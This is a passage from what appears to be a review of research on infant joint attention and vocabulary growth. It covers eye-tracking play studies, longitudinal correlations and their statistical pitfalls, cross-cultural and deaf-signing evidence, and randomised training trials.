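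The 27% figure describes a single moment, and more infants may have glanced at the face in the preceding seconds. They could also have noticed a turning head in their peripheral vision. Gaze following therefore probably contributes to the overlap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

Eye contact had no clear connection with the start of shared looking either. This fits poorly with natural pedagogy, the theory that eye contact tells infants to expect a lesson, although a parent who is already playing with a child may not need to keep giving that signal. *Shared Multimodal Input Through Social Coordination* (2022) also reports that parents and infants coordinate mainly through the parent's handling of objects. In that study, infants raised with one language and infants raised with two both looked more at the parent's hands as they got older.

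Watching a partner handle an object can guide attention only to things within reach. A mother who wants her child to notice a bird on a roof has to point or rely on her gaze. Yu and Smith acknowledged this limit. They knew of no direct evidence on how much of an infant's social life involves handling objects, but they expected meals and getting dressed to provide many occasions for it.

### Whether a parent's attention prolongs the infant's

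A parent's attention might also help an infant stay interested in a toy. Yu and Smith (2016), in *The Social Origins of Sustained Attention in One-Year-Old Human Infants*, tested this with 36 infants aged 11 to 13 months, using much the same set-up. They defined sustained attention as an unbroken look at one toy for at least three seconds. About 65% of these long looks overlapped with a look by the parent at the same toy. The overlapping looks lasted 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for the other long looks.

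This difference proves little by itself, because a longer look gives the parent more time to join in. Yu and Smith therefore made three further comparisons:

- If parents had simply caught looks that were going to be long anyway, the looks they joined late should have been longer than those they joined early. There was no reliable difference (5.2 seconds against 4.9).
- Infants looked for longer when the parent's look overlapped with theirs for longer. This was true even when the parent was the first to look away (5.8 seconds against 4.8).
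- After a long shared look, infants kept looking at the toy for another 2.1 seconds once the sharing had ended. After a short one, they managed only 1.0.

Yu and Smith compare the parent to someone who steadies a child's bicycle and then lets go. But a particularly interesting toy could produce the second and third results without the parent's help, by holding both partners' attention for longer. Parents may also stay with a toy because they see the infant is absorbed in it. Yu and Smith did not randomly assign parents to look or not look, and they describe their results as correlational. They suggest an experiment in which some parents always attend to what the infant is looking at, while others do so only when cued.

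Parents who look at a toy often touch it and talk about it too, so their looking may not be what holds the infant's attention. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction* (Boorom and Salley, 2026) reviews evidence that a parent's naming and touching are also linked to longer infant looks, although shared looking is linked to them even without naming or touching. *Parent Speech in Free Play Is Guided by Infant Attention* (2026) reports that infants' long looks at a toy were about 1.2 seconds shorter when the parent was talking about a different toy. Looks also lasted longer if the infant had already been looking for some time before the parent spoke, so the infant's own interest matters too.

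### Long looks and later vocabulary

If a parent's attention does prolong the infant's, this could explain why children who share attention more with their caregivers tend to have larger vocabularies later. In social-pragmatic accounts, the link comes from the child's understanding of what the caregiver means. Boorom and Salley describe an alternative, the sustained-attention hypothesis, in which the caregiver's attention helps by keeping the infant looking at the toy, which gives the infant more time to connect the toy with its name.

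The main evidence for this comes from the same Indiana laboratory. Twenty-six infants played with a parent at nine months, this time with everyday toys. The parents later filled in a checklist of the words their children understood at 12 and 15 months. Neither the number of times parents named toys nor the quality of the infants' attention during naming on its own predicted vocabulary. So the researchers multiplied the two, which gave a rough measure of how much well-timed naming each infant had heard. The table shows how three versions of this measure correlated with vocabulary.

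| While the parent was naming the toy | Vocabulary at 12 months | Vocabulary at 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Infant in a long look at it, parent also looking | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Infant in a long look at it, parent not looking at it | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Both looking at it, but the infant's look was short | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Long looks predicted vocabulary whether or not the parent was looking too, but shared looking without a long look did not. Long looks explained 61% of the variation in vocabulary at 12 months, and including shared looking added less than one percentage point. Shared looking explained 37% on its own, and including long looks added 25 points.

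If this is right, shared attention helps only indirectly. A child who was fascinated by the duck and heard its name at the right moment would learn the word just as well whether or not the mother was also looking at it. The mother would still help by keeping the child interested and choosing when to speak, but the child wouldn't need to know that she was attending to anything.

The results don't quite establish this. The bottom row of the table covers only short looks, which made up about 7% of naming time. Perhaps infants learn little from short looks, whether or not anyone shares them. The top two rows are a fairer test of sharing because both cover long looks by the infant. In those rows, the correlation is higher when the parent is looking too, but with only 26 infants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

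The middle row also includes moments when the parent is attending to the infant. Parents at play spend over a third of their time looking at the infant's face. If a mother looks at her child's face and says "duck" while the child examines the duck, the coding scheme records no joint attention because she is not looking at the duck. Most psychologists who use a stricter definition would want to count this as joint attention.

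Age could also matter, since these infants were nine months old and even Baldwin's youngest group, at 14 to 15 months, couldn't yet use a speaker's gaze to work out which toy a word referred to. Reading intentions could become important later even if it contributes nothing at nine months. Infants who concentrate well may also learn words faster for reasons unrelated to how long they looked at a particular toy.

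### The infant's view when a toy is named

A child who hears a new word could in principle connect it with anything in sight. Psychologists trace this problem, called referential ambiguity, back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and many theories of word learning try to explain how children overcome it. There is little room for confusion when the child sees only three toys on an otherwise bare table.

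In *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much ambiguity infants face. They scattered 24 toys over a playroom floor and tracked the gaze of 36 infants, aged about 19 months on average, as they played with a parent. The researchers did not tell the parents that the study was about words. Each time a parent named a toy, the researchers calculated how much of the next three seconds the infant spent looking at it.

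In 65% of naming events, infants either looked at the named toy the whole time or didn't look at it at all, even though there were many toys around. The two outcomes were about equally common. When infants didn't look at the named toy, they usually spent most of the time looking at one other toy. The pattern was the same for familiar and unfamiliar names, and for toys that parents named often or seldom. Infants also tended to settle on one toy when the parent was silent, so this wasn't a special response to hearing a name.

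The infant therefore usually sees only one candidate for the word, and it may be the wrong one. This makes each naming event less confusing but potentially more misleading. Repetition can correct the mistakes. Suppose a child hears "duck" twelve times, looking at the duck four times and at a different toy each of the other eight times. The duck is still the best match by a wide margin. But if the child looks at the same ball all eight times, the child will have good reason to think "duck" means the ball.

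Infants look at the right toy partly because they see play from very close up. Peters and colleagues note that objects tend to take up more of an infant's view than of a parent's. When the child lifts a toy to look at it, or the parent holds it in front of the child's face, the toy becomes large and central in the child's view and may hide some of the others. Hand movements therefore affect what the infant can see, as well as helping the two partners coordinate where they look.

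Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, tested whether a toy's size and position attract infants' attention. They took 44 still images from head cameras that 12-month-olds had worn during play, each from a moment when a parent named a toy. The named toy filled about a fifth of the picture in some images and about a twentieth in others, and was either near the centre or off to one side. They showed these images for seven seconds each to 49 other infants of the same age. Some infants heard a recorded voice name the toy halfway through, while the others heard no name.

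The images contained about twelve objects on average, but infants looked at only about five and spent more than half of their time on just one. They spent 48% of their looking time on the named toy when it was large and 31% when it was small. The share was 52% when the toy was central and 27% when it was off-centre, and it rose to over 60% when the toy was both large and central.

Hearing a toy's name made no detectable difference to how long infants looked at it. In the last three seconds, they looked at the toy 37% of the time if they had heard its name and 40% if they hadn't. They also didn't look at it reliably more when their parents had reported that they knew the word. At this age, naming a toy apparently does little to draw a child's eyes to it in a cluttered picture, so a parent does better to name it when the child is already looking.

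However, the infants saw the toys on a screen, and nobody held up the duck or responded when the child found it. Zhang and Yu suggest that infants may therefore have had little reason to respond to the name. The researchers also chose the images by hand to get equal numbers of large and small toys, so we can't infer from these results how often a named toy is large and central in real play. Studies of toy play may overstate how often caregivers talk about what the child can see, because over whole days at home they rarely do.

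### Looking together without knowing it

An eye tracker can't detect whether either partner is aware of sharing attention, so these studies can't show that awareness is unnecessary for learning. Sander and colleagues found that coordinated joint attention predicted vocabulary better than gaze overlap did.

Peters and colleagues tested whether a child's view contains enough information to tell if the parent is looking at the same toy. They recorded 27 toddlers and their parents playing with 24 toys, then trained an image-recognition network on single frames from the children's cameras. In every frame the child was looking at a toy, and the network had to classify whether the parent was looking at it too. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a second network did equally well with frames from the parents' cameras. When both partners were looking at the same toy,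 the networks were most accurate if both were holding it and least accurate if neither was holding anything visible.

Peters and colleagues take this as support for their view that toddlers needn't check a parent's eyes to be aware of sharing attention. An accuracy of 62% is modest, but a real child also sees movement and hears the parent talking, which gives them much more information than a single frame. It is uncertain whether toddlers use this information, because a child can look at the mother's hand and the duck without thinking about her attention.

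## Long-term studies of joint attention and vocabulary

Long-term studies measure how well infants share attention at around their first birthday, then count how many words they know months or years later. In the best-known studies, all with hearing and typically developing children, infants who shared attention more went on to have larger vocabularies. But these studies were small, and the results of more recent ones differ on how strong the link is.

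### The early findings

Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello followed 24 infants from 9 to 15 months and found that two measures predicted early gestures and words: how long mother and infant spent engaged with the same thing, and how much the mother talked about what the infant was already attending to. The second result agrees with Tomasello and Farrar's experiment, in which toddlers learned an object's name better if they were already focused on the object. But both measures depend on both mother and infant, so we can't tell whether some infants are better at sharing attention or some mothers make it easier.

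Morales, Mundy and colleagues (2000), in *Responding to Joint Attention Across the 6- Through 24-Month Age Period*, measured how well infants themselves follow an adult's attention. They tested 22 infants eight times between 6 and 24 months. An adult turned to look at a target to the left of, to the right of or behind the infant, while saying the infant's name three times. From eight months on, the adult also pointed. The score was the percentage of trials on which the infant turned the same way. The researchers later measured vocabulary with a parent checklist at 24 and 30 months, and with two standard tests at 30 months.

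Each infant's average attention score from 6 to 18 months correlated 0.55 with the checklist at 30 months, 0.66 with the test of expressive vocabulary and 0.65 with the test of receptive vocabulary. The attention scores therefore account for about 42% of the variation in receptive vocabulary, which is a lot for such a simple test. Vocabulary at 24 months explained 29% of the variation in the checklist at 30 months, and adding the attention scores raised this to 54%.

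The adults in that test looked, spoke and usually pointed all at once, so the infants may have been responding to more than gaze. Brooks and Meltzoff (2008), in *Infant gaze following and pointing predict accelerated vocabulary growth through two years*, removed the speech and pointing. An experimenter made eye contact with each of 32 infants aged 10 or 11 months, then silently turned her head and eyes to one of two identical targets and kept looking at it until 6.5 seconds had passed. Each infant had four trials. Parents filled in vocabulary checklists up to age two, but only 25 completed the one at that age.

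How often infants turned the right way didn't predict how fast their vocabularies grew, and neither did how quickly they turned. Only the length of their looks at the right target did. In the model that Brooks and Meltzoff fitted, expressive vocabulary grows with the square of the time since the first birthday:

words = (1.87 + 0.54 × average look in seconds) × (age in months − 12)²

At 24 months the last term is 144. An infant whose looks averaged 2.43 seconds, one standard deviation above the mean, would say about 458 words, compared with about 272 for an infant one standard deviation below the mean.

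The second infant, with the figure of 272 words, is in effect one who didn't follow the experimenter's gaze at all. One standard deviation below the mean is 0.03 seconds, but the researchers ignored any look shorter than a third of a second and gave a zero to infants who never looked at the right target. The gap of 186 words is therefore between an infant who didn't follow the experimenter's gaze and one who followed it and then looked at the target for a good while.

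The long looks also resemble the sustained attention that Yu and Smith measured. Brooks and Meltzoff doubt that a longer attention span explains their result, because infants look at a target more often and for longer when the adult turns towards it with her eyes open than when her eyes are closed. This is good evidence that infants in general notice whether an adult's eyes are open, but the infants who looked longest may have done so for some other reason.

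About a third of the infants pointed during the session. The model predicts that these infants would have 478 words at age two, compared with 311 for the others. Looking time and pointing both still predicted vocabulary growth when Brooks and Meltzoff controlled for the mother's education. *The role of dyadic combinations of infants' behaviors* also reports that infants who pointed more at around 9 to 11 months had larger receptive vocabularies several years later.

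### Why reviewers disagree

Çetinçelik and colleagues found 17 studies linking gaze following to vocabulary and concluded that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" a meaningful relationship. A year later, Astor and Gredebäck reviewed research on gaze following and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* (Wengman and Forssman, 2025) notes that most of the studies in that review reported null findings. Wengman and Forssman suspect that researchers have overstated the link partly because they run so many tests.

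Morales and colleagues correlated attention scores at eight ages with four measures of vocabulary, which makes 32 correlations, not counting the averages. Eight were statistically significant. A reviewer who counts studies rather than tests will record one success and miss the 24 correlations that were not significant.

Suppose there were no link at all. At the usual threshold, each test would still have a 5% chance of giving a significant result by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result in 32 would be

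1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

The real figure is lower because the results of tests on the same infants tend to be correlated. But it is high enough that a dozen research groups could each find something to report without dishonesty, and later papers could cite all twelve as support.

Chance alone would usually produce one or two significant results out of 32, though, and Morales and colleagues had eight, all in the expected direction. But the results don't form a sensible pattern. Scores at 12 months correlated 0.46 with vocabulary at 24 months, but close to zero with all three measures at 30 months. Scores at 10 months correlated 0.59 with receptive vocabulary at 30 months, the highest figure for any single age, but −0.22 with the checklist at 24 months. Each session had only three or six trials, so some of this inconsistency is probably noise. That is the best argument for using the average, which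 is more reliable than any one session.

The link also differs between studies. According to Çetinçelik and colleagues' review, Markus and colleagues found that responding to joint attention at 12 months predicted later expressive vocabulary but not receptive vocabulary. A 1998 paper by Morales and colleagues found that gaze following at six months predicted receptive but not expressive vocabulary, although the missing link to expressive vocabulary isn't very informative because few children say enough words at 12 months. The 1998 paper was also an earlier report on the same infants as the 2000 study, so the two aren't independent evidence of a link.

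Small samples also exaggerate the strength of a link. With 22 infants, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study this size can reach significance only if its estimate is more than twice that.

### A larger study with a plan made in advance

Wengman and Forssman registered their hypotheses and analysis before looking at the data from their study of 70 Swedish children, which can limit the problem of multiple tests. At 10, 12 and 18 months, an experimenter looked and pointed at posters around the room to measure how well each child responded to joint attention. To measure how well the child initiated it, the experimenter held toys just out of reach and counted how often the child looked back and forth between toy and adult. Parents filled in a 90-word vocabulary checklist at the same ages and again at 24 months. The researchers also filmed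 parents helping with a shape sorter and sharing a picture book, and rated how supportive they were.

Neither skill significantly predicted vocabulary at the next visit once the researchers controlled for age. The result for responding and receptive vocabulary narrowly missed the 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.052). This is weak evidence for a small link and shouldn't be taken as evidence that there is none. There was no sign of a link between responding and expressive vocabulary (p = 0.82).

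The simple correlations were much smaller than those in the early studies. Responding at 12 months correlated 0.29 with receptive vocabulary at 18 months and 0.19 at 24 months, so it accounted for about 8% and 4% of the variation. The checklist may have been too easy at 24 months, since parents reported that the average child understood 85 of the 90 words. Only 50 parents completed it at that age, and Wengman and Forssman estimated the missing scores statistically.

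Parental support did predict receptive vocabulary (p = 0.005). The link between responding to joint attention and receptive vocabulary also depended on how supportive the parent was (interaction p = 0.032). Wengman and Forssman describe this as consistent with their prediction that good attention skills would help most when parents were supportive. This makes sense, since a child who follows a mother's point to a duck will learn its name only if somebody says it.

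But the researchers tested four interactions, one for each combination of attention skill and type of vocabulary, and the other three weren't significant. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Other researchers need to replicate this result before parents or engineers rely on it.

Capelli, Grumi and colleagues (2025), in *Joint attention and exogenous attention allocation during mother-infant interaction at 12 months*, didn't find an overall effect of initiating joint attention either. They watched 46 one-year-olds over a video call and counted how often each looked from the source of a sound to the mother and back again. This count didn't predict what share of the child's words were verbs and adjectives a year later. Infants who spent more time looking towards the sound had smaller vocabularies and a lower share of verbs and adjectives, but only the link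 with verbs and adjectives held after correction for the number of tests.

### Two definitions applied to the same recordings

In these recent studies, researchers scored the infant's behavior, mostly during interaction with an examiner. Sander and colleagues instead scored infants and their mothers together, and compared the gaze-overlap definition of joint attention with the coordinated one. They used existing recordings of 12-month-olds playing for about ten minutes in a laboratory in north-west England.

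The recordings weren't made for this purpose, and the researchers had to leave out 50 pairs, which left 39. In 41 of the excluded pairs, one partner's gaze was visible less than 20% of the time. Six had no episode of joint attention under at least one definition, two had no vocabulary data, and in one the caregiver was a father. Dropping the six with little joint attention also removed some of the variation the researchers wanted to study.

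Mothers named a toy 634 times. Of these naming events, 116 came during joint attention under both the gaze overlap and coordinated definitions, 84 under gaze overlap only, 186 under the coordinated definition only, and 248 under neither. Episodes of gaze overlap lasted 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 28.97 seconds for coordinated joint attention.

Pairs that scored highly under one definition didn't reliably score highly under the other. The share of naming time that fell within joint attention had a correlation of only 0.19 between the two definitions, and the average length of episodes only 0.07. Psychologists who use different definitions are therefore measuring almost unrelated things, even though they call both joint attention.

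Sander and colleagues then tried to predict expressive vocabulary at 15 months. Their baseline model used the child's expressive vocabulary at 12 months and how often the mother named toys. They added the share of naming time and the average length of episodes under each definition to this baseline. The table compares the models by AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra predictors. A lower AIC is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence. The last column shows how much of the variation each model explained, on average, in children left out of the fitting.

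| Model | AIC | Variation explained in new children |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 832.6 | Not given |
| Baseline and gaze overlap | 822.5 | 57% |
| Baseline and coordinated joint attention | 694.8 | 62% |

Both definitions improved on the baseline, and the coordinated one fitted much better than gaze overlap. Under the coordinated definition, children had larger vocabularies if episodes were longer and if more of the naming happened during them. Under gaze overlap, only the share of naming time predicted vocabulary, and it no longer did so in an analysis that included the measures from both definitions. Results for vocabulary at 18 months were broadly similar.

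The AIC difference of 128 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The regression counts each of the 395 words on each child's checklist as a separate trial, giving more than 15,000 trials from 39 children. But a child who says "duck" is also more likely to say "ball", so the words aren't separate pieces of evidence. The last column of the table is a fairer comparison because it tests predictions for whole children rather than single words. The coordinated definition has only a slight advantage there, and each test group contained about four children.

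The equipment may also have weakened the results for gaze overlap. Coders judged where people were looking from hand-held camera video, and they agreed on the parent's gaze only 70% of the time. Such errors affect a definition based on half-second overlaps more than one that also counts touch, gesture and speech. In the Indiana laboratory's study, which used eye trackers, shared looking alone predicted vocabulary well.

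The length of gaze-overlap episodes did not predict vocabulary, and Sander and colleagues suggest this may be because it varied too little. But its standard deviation was about 80% of the mean, as it was for the length of coordinated episodes.

If coordinated joint attention is the better predictor, awareness of sharing is only one possible reason. The definition sets a three-second minimum and allows interruptions of less than five seconds, so it picks out long periods of interest in one toy. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that this builds sustained attention into the measure. Their result therefore fits both the social-pragmatic account and the idea that a mother helps mainly by keeping her child interested.

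### What else could produce the link

Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish that children learn words by sharing attention. The table shows which alternative explanations the main studies controlled for. "Checked" means the researchers tested whether a factor predicted vocabulary, found that it didn't, and left it out of their main models.

| Study | Earlier vocabulary | Parent's behaviour | Parent's education | General ability |
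|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | Yes, at 24 months | No | No | No |
| Brooks and Meltzoff | No | No | Yes, the mother's | No |
| Wengman and Forssman | No | Yes | Checked | Checked |
| Sander and colleagues | Yes, at 12 months | Only how often she named toys | No | No |

A responsive parent could produce the correlation by making the child more interested in following her gaze and, separately, teaching more words by talking about whatever the child does. *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following*, a study of 118 infants by Astor, Lindskog and colleagues, found that attachment quality predicted gaze following at six months. Donnellan (2019) reports that the best predictor of expressive language up to age two was how often infants made sounds while looking at the caregiver's face and got a prompt, relevant response. This measure depends on the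 caregiver as much as the infant.

Parents also pass on their genes. A mother who learned to talk early may have a child who does the same, and she may also talk to her baby more. Twin research has found that genes strongly influence whether five-month-olds prefer to look at a person's eyes or mouth, so they may well influence gaze following too. None of the four studies in the table can separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, but a randomised programme can, because parents are assigned to the training at random.

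General ability is a less convincing explanation for the link between joint attention and later vocabulary. Çetinçelik and colleagues describe a study by Mundy and colleagues in which responding to joint attention at 14 months predicted expressive language at 24 months, even after controlling for general cognitive development. Brooks and Meltzoff's measures of gaze following didn't correlate with pointing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that some infants are just more socially skilled than others. Some infants may still be more interested than others in people who are talking. *Attention to the mouth and gaze following in infancy predict language development* (2015) reports that 12-month-olds who looked more at a speaker's mouth later had larger expressive vocabularies.

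Finally, knowing words may help infants share attention. A child who understands "duck" has a reason to look around when someone says it. In Wengman and Forssman's data, receptive vocabulary at 10 months correlated 0.31 with responding to joint attention at 12 months, while responding at 10 months correlated only 0.18 with receptive vocabulary at 12 months. The figures for expressive vocabulary were almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.17. With 70 children, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that attention comes first.

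To rule this explanation out, researchers need to control for the words children already know when their attention is measured. Sander and colleagues controlled for expressive vocabulary, but their 12-month-olds said only about seven words on average and probably understood many more. Morales and colleagues controlled for vocabulary at 24 months, six months after the last of the attention tests they averaged. By then, a child who started out with more words could already have made gains in both attention and vocabulary because of them.

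## Evidence across cultures, from deaf children and from training trials

Most of the children in the studies described so far were hearing children from Europe or North America, where many parents regularly sit down with a child and name toys. In some communities, caregivers seldom do this with infants. If those infants still learn to talk on time, frequent sessions like these can't be necessary for learning language, though they might speed it up. The best way to test whether they do is to randomly assign some families to a programme that increases joint attention and compare how many words the children in each group learn.

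### Gaze following in four countries

Nine-month-olds seem to follow gaze about equally well in very different places. In *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures*, Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues (2025) tested 809 infants in Sweden, Bhutan, Zimbabwe and a refugee camp in Uganda. The infants watched videos of an adult who turned to look at one of two toys. Each infant's score was the number of times they looked from the adult's face to that toy, minus the number of times they looked from the face to the other. The country averages ranged from 1.2 to 1.6, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

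The families' average household income was €22 a month in the Ugandan camp and over €4,700 in both Swedish samples. Among the mothers, 145 had seen someone killed and 72 had survived torture. The infants of these mothers, and of mothers with severe symptoms of depression, followed gaze about as much as the other infants did.

Some of the same researchers had previously argued, partly from one of the two Swedish samples, that gaze following depends on good interaction with a mentally healthy mother. That sample still shows the link with depression, but none of the other four does. Gredebäck and colleagues now think gaze following develops from experiences that nearly every infant has.

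The test was noisy. On average, infants looked at the right toy on 3.4 of up to 16 trials and at the wrong toy on 2.1, and on most of the others they kept looking at the adult's face. The researchers calculated that they were very likely to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between groups. But that is about 1.15 points, almost as much as the average score of 1.3, so the study could have missed smaller differences. The observed differences by mothers' depression and traumatic experiences were all below a tenth of a standard deviation, which is more reassuring. However, the researchers didn't watch the mothers interact with their infants, and used the mothers' mental health as a rough guide to how those interactions went.

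Bard and colleagues argue that joint attention develops in ways specific to each culture, and that following a distant person's gaze suits the hands-off style of child-rearing common in wealthy Western countries. An infant who spends the day against a caregiver's body might share attention through touch or posture instead. Gredebäck and colleagues accept that such cues probably exist, and claim only that following gaze at a distance is universal. Both could be right if nearly all infants can follow gaze by nine months but their community determines how often anyone uses that ability to teach them a word.

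### Infants whose caregivers rarely talk to them

Tseltal Maya mothers in the highlands of southern Mexico carry their infants in a sling for most of the day and seldom speak to them in the first year. When they do, they often give a brief instruction such as "don't cry". *Early language experience in a Tseltal Mayan village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) reports on daylong recordings of ten children under about three. In an average hour, people spoke to the child for 3.6 minutes and to each other, within the child's hearing, for 21 minutes. Estimates of speech to children in the United States and Canada are at least three times higher. *The shape of language experience in two traditional communities* (Casillas, 2019) reports that adults on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea also rarely address young children, though their ideas about talking to children are reportedly very different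 from those of the Tseltal.

The Tseltal children nevertheless said their first words at the same age as Western children, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* (2020). They may still have known fewer words. *Early consonant production in Tseltal and Yélî* (2021) cautions that some speech milestones, such as the start of babbling, vary little with a child's surroundings, whereas vocabulary varies a good deal.

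Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested word knowledge directly in 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of two screens showing, for example, a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed, so she couldn't give the answer away by looking, and named one of the pictures when prompted through headphones. Infants spent about 12 percentage points more of their looking time on a picture when she named it than when she named the other one, and 17 of the 21 showed a difference in this direction.

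American infants in an earlier study scored about 7 points at 6 to 9 months, 6 at 10 to 13 months and 29 at 14 to 16 months. The Tseltal infants scored 4, 13 and 25 at similar ages. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that infants need a lot of speech addressed to them before they can learn any words. They don't show that the two populations know equally many words, because each age group had so few infants and the studies used different words and pictures.

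The infants could have learned those nouns from the little speech addressed to them. In a second experiment, Foushee and Srinivasan used greeting terms that Tseltal adults choose according to each other's age and sex. Nobody addresses an infant with these terms, so an infant can learn them only by overhearing. Shown two faces, infants looked about 14 points more at the one that matched the greeting. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 15 infants supplied enough data for a score.

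A further analysis did give a highly significant result (p < 0.001), but it treated every fiftieth of a second of looking as separate evidence, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The overhearing result alone would be only promising, but experiments with older children support the same conclusion.

Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan reported in 2001 that children aged two and a half learned new words as well from watching one adult speak to another as from being addressed themselves. The German two-year-olds in Bannard and Tomasello's experiment did worse at pointing to toys whose names they had overheard, but in that experiment the speaker was behind a screen. Foushee and Srinivasan point out that most overhearing experiments make the task easy. The adults repeat and stress a single word, often look or point at the object, and give the child little else to attend to.

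Children may also get better at learning by watching others if they have to rely on it. Correa-Chávez and Rogoff studied 120 children aged 5 to 11 who waited with another toy while an adult showed their sibling how to build one. Guatemalan Maya children whose mothers had little Western schooling watched more and learned more than both European American children and Maya children whose mothers had more schooling, so the difference seems to depend on how families organise learning. Infants learning words may differ from these school-age children learning to build toys.

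Other evidence favours speech addressed to the child. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow found that toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, compared with 605 in Chicago. Yet the variety of words adults addressed to the Maya children at 24 months predicted their later vocabulary, while the variety the children overheard did not. *What counts as effective input for word learning?* (Shneidman, Arroyo and colleagues, 2012) found much the same in American households. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has linked the amount of speech children could overhear to their vocabulary growth.

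These results could be consistent if overheard speech is so plentiful that a bit more of it makes no difference. Learning may depend on how much of it a child attends to, which an audio recording can't measure. Speech addressed to the child would then speed up learning without being the only way to start.

Tseltal infants still have some shared focus to learn from. An infant looking over the mother's shoulder sees roughly what she sees, including the person she is greeting, and the greeting is loud and has a distinctive melody. The two may often look at the same person just as the mother says the word, which would count as gaze overlap even though she isn't trying to teach. So the Tseltal results are evidence against the need for caregiver-led teaching, but a learner may still need to know what the speaker is attending to.

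### Deaf children learning to sign

A hearing child can look at a duck while hearing its name, but a deaf child learning a sign language usually has to look at the duck and the signer in turn. Parents can tap the child or wave to get attention, wait until the child looks up, or sign where the child is already looking.

In *Caregivers Use Joint Attention to Support Sign Language Acquisition in Deaf Children*, Sander, Rowland and Lieberman (2025) filmed 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing children playing with a parent in American Sign Language. The children were between nine months and nearly six years old, and 44 of the parents were deaf. The researchers used a version of the coordinated definition of joint attention, which doesn't require the partners to look at the same object at the same time. About 82% of naming events fell within episodes of joint attention, which lasted 18 seconds on average.

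Under the gaze-overlap definition, many of these naming events would count as failures, because the child has to look away from the toy to see its name signed. Yet deaf children who see a sign language from an early age acquire it on a typical timescale, so looking at an object at the moment it is named can't be essential. An associative account can accommodate this if children can briefly keep an object in mind, as the children in the bucket experiments evidently could.

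Parents of 36 of the children also filled in a checklist of the signs their child produced. The table shows how three features of joint attention were related to the checklist results.

| Feature of joint attention | Variation in vocabulary explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bids that succeeded | 30% | < 0.001 |
| Average length of episodes | 14% | 0.03 |
| Share of episodes the child began | 8% | 0.10 |

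Children whose success rate was 10 percentage points higher knew about 40 more signs on average, nearly 8% of the checklist. But these models don't include the child's age. A five-year-old knows more signs than a one-year-old and can keep a game going for longer, so age alone could produce both significant links. The researchers also measured vocabulary at the time of the play session, so the results can't show which came first.

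The third result doesn't mean that parents can ignore the child's interests, because the coding is based on who first makes a deliberate bid. If a child is absorbed in a toy duck and the parent signs "duck", the episode counts as parent-led even though the parent was following the child's interest. Sander, Rowland and Lieberman suspect that many of the parent-led episodes, which made up about 80% of the total, were like this.

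Parents also adjusted their signing when a word was new. For some sessions, the researchers brought toys such as an armadillo and a dragonfruit and taught the parents signs for them borrowed from other sign languages. Parents repeated these signs 2.3 times per episode, compared with 1.7 for familiar ones. The first time they used a new sign, they also waited longer between gaining the child's attention and signing. Dafoe and colleagues have this kind of adjustment in mind when they describe teaching as a cooperative skill.

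### Training programmes for autistic children

Autistic children are an obvious group for training trials because many seldom try to share attention. *Infants later diagnosed with autism follow adults’ gaze*, from Uppsala University, reports that these infants follow gaze but rarely initiate joint attention.

In the best-known trial, Kasari and colleagues randomly assigned 58 autistic three- and four-year-olds to joint-attention training, training in pretend play, or a control group. Both kinds of training took half an hour a day for five or six weeks, and the control group received only the treatment programme that all the children were already attending. Afterwards, the children trained in joint attention showed objects to others more often and responded better to bids for joint attention. They also initiated it more when playing with their mothers, who hadn't delivered the training.

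A year later, both trained groups had gained more expressive language than the control group. Among children who had started with the least language, those trained in joint attention gained the most. The researchers traced 40 of the children five years after the trial. Among those who could speak, both trained groups had larger spoken vocabularies than the control group.

This is some of the best evidence that training can produce lasting gains in language, but it's less clear that joint attention was responsible. Children trained in pretend play gained about as much overall. Therapists in both groups followed the child's lead and talked about what the child was doing, so the play group probably got plenty of shared attention too. Either programme might have worked more through this responsive talk than through the children's own skill at sharing attention.

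A 2016 meta-analysis by Murza and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials and found that such programmes moderately improve autistic children's joint attention. The evidence that this improvement carries over to language is weaker. Stallworthy, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, note that some successful programmes improved language only where joint attention had also improved. This would be expected if joint attention were the cause, but although children were randomly assigned to the training, whether they responded to it was not random. Those who respond well may be about to make progress in language anyway.

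Even if joint attention is the cause, a child who rarely shares attention has more to gain from practice than one who already shares it often.

### Programmes for parents of typically developing children

Trials with other families have mostly trained the parent. In the trial closest to joint attention, McGillion and colleagues (2017) had parents practise talking about whatever their infant was attending to. Researchers in Uppsala taught parents to share picture books interactively, as did Noble and colleagues (2020) in *The impact of interactive shared book reading on children's language skills*. In *Failure to replicate effects of parent‐delivered early language intervention*, Burgoyne, Boundy and colleagues (2025) tested a more general course of language teaching for parents to deliver at home.

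| Trial | Children | Training | Comparison group | Effect on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGillion and colleagues | 142, aged 11 months | A video, then 15 minutes' practice a day for a month | Dental health advice | More words at 15 and 18 months in poorer families, but not at 24 months |
| Uppsala | 115, aged 10 months | Five weekly classes and 10 minutes' reading a day | Five classes on child development | None after a week, larger vocabulary at 18 months |
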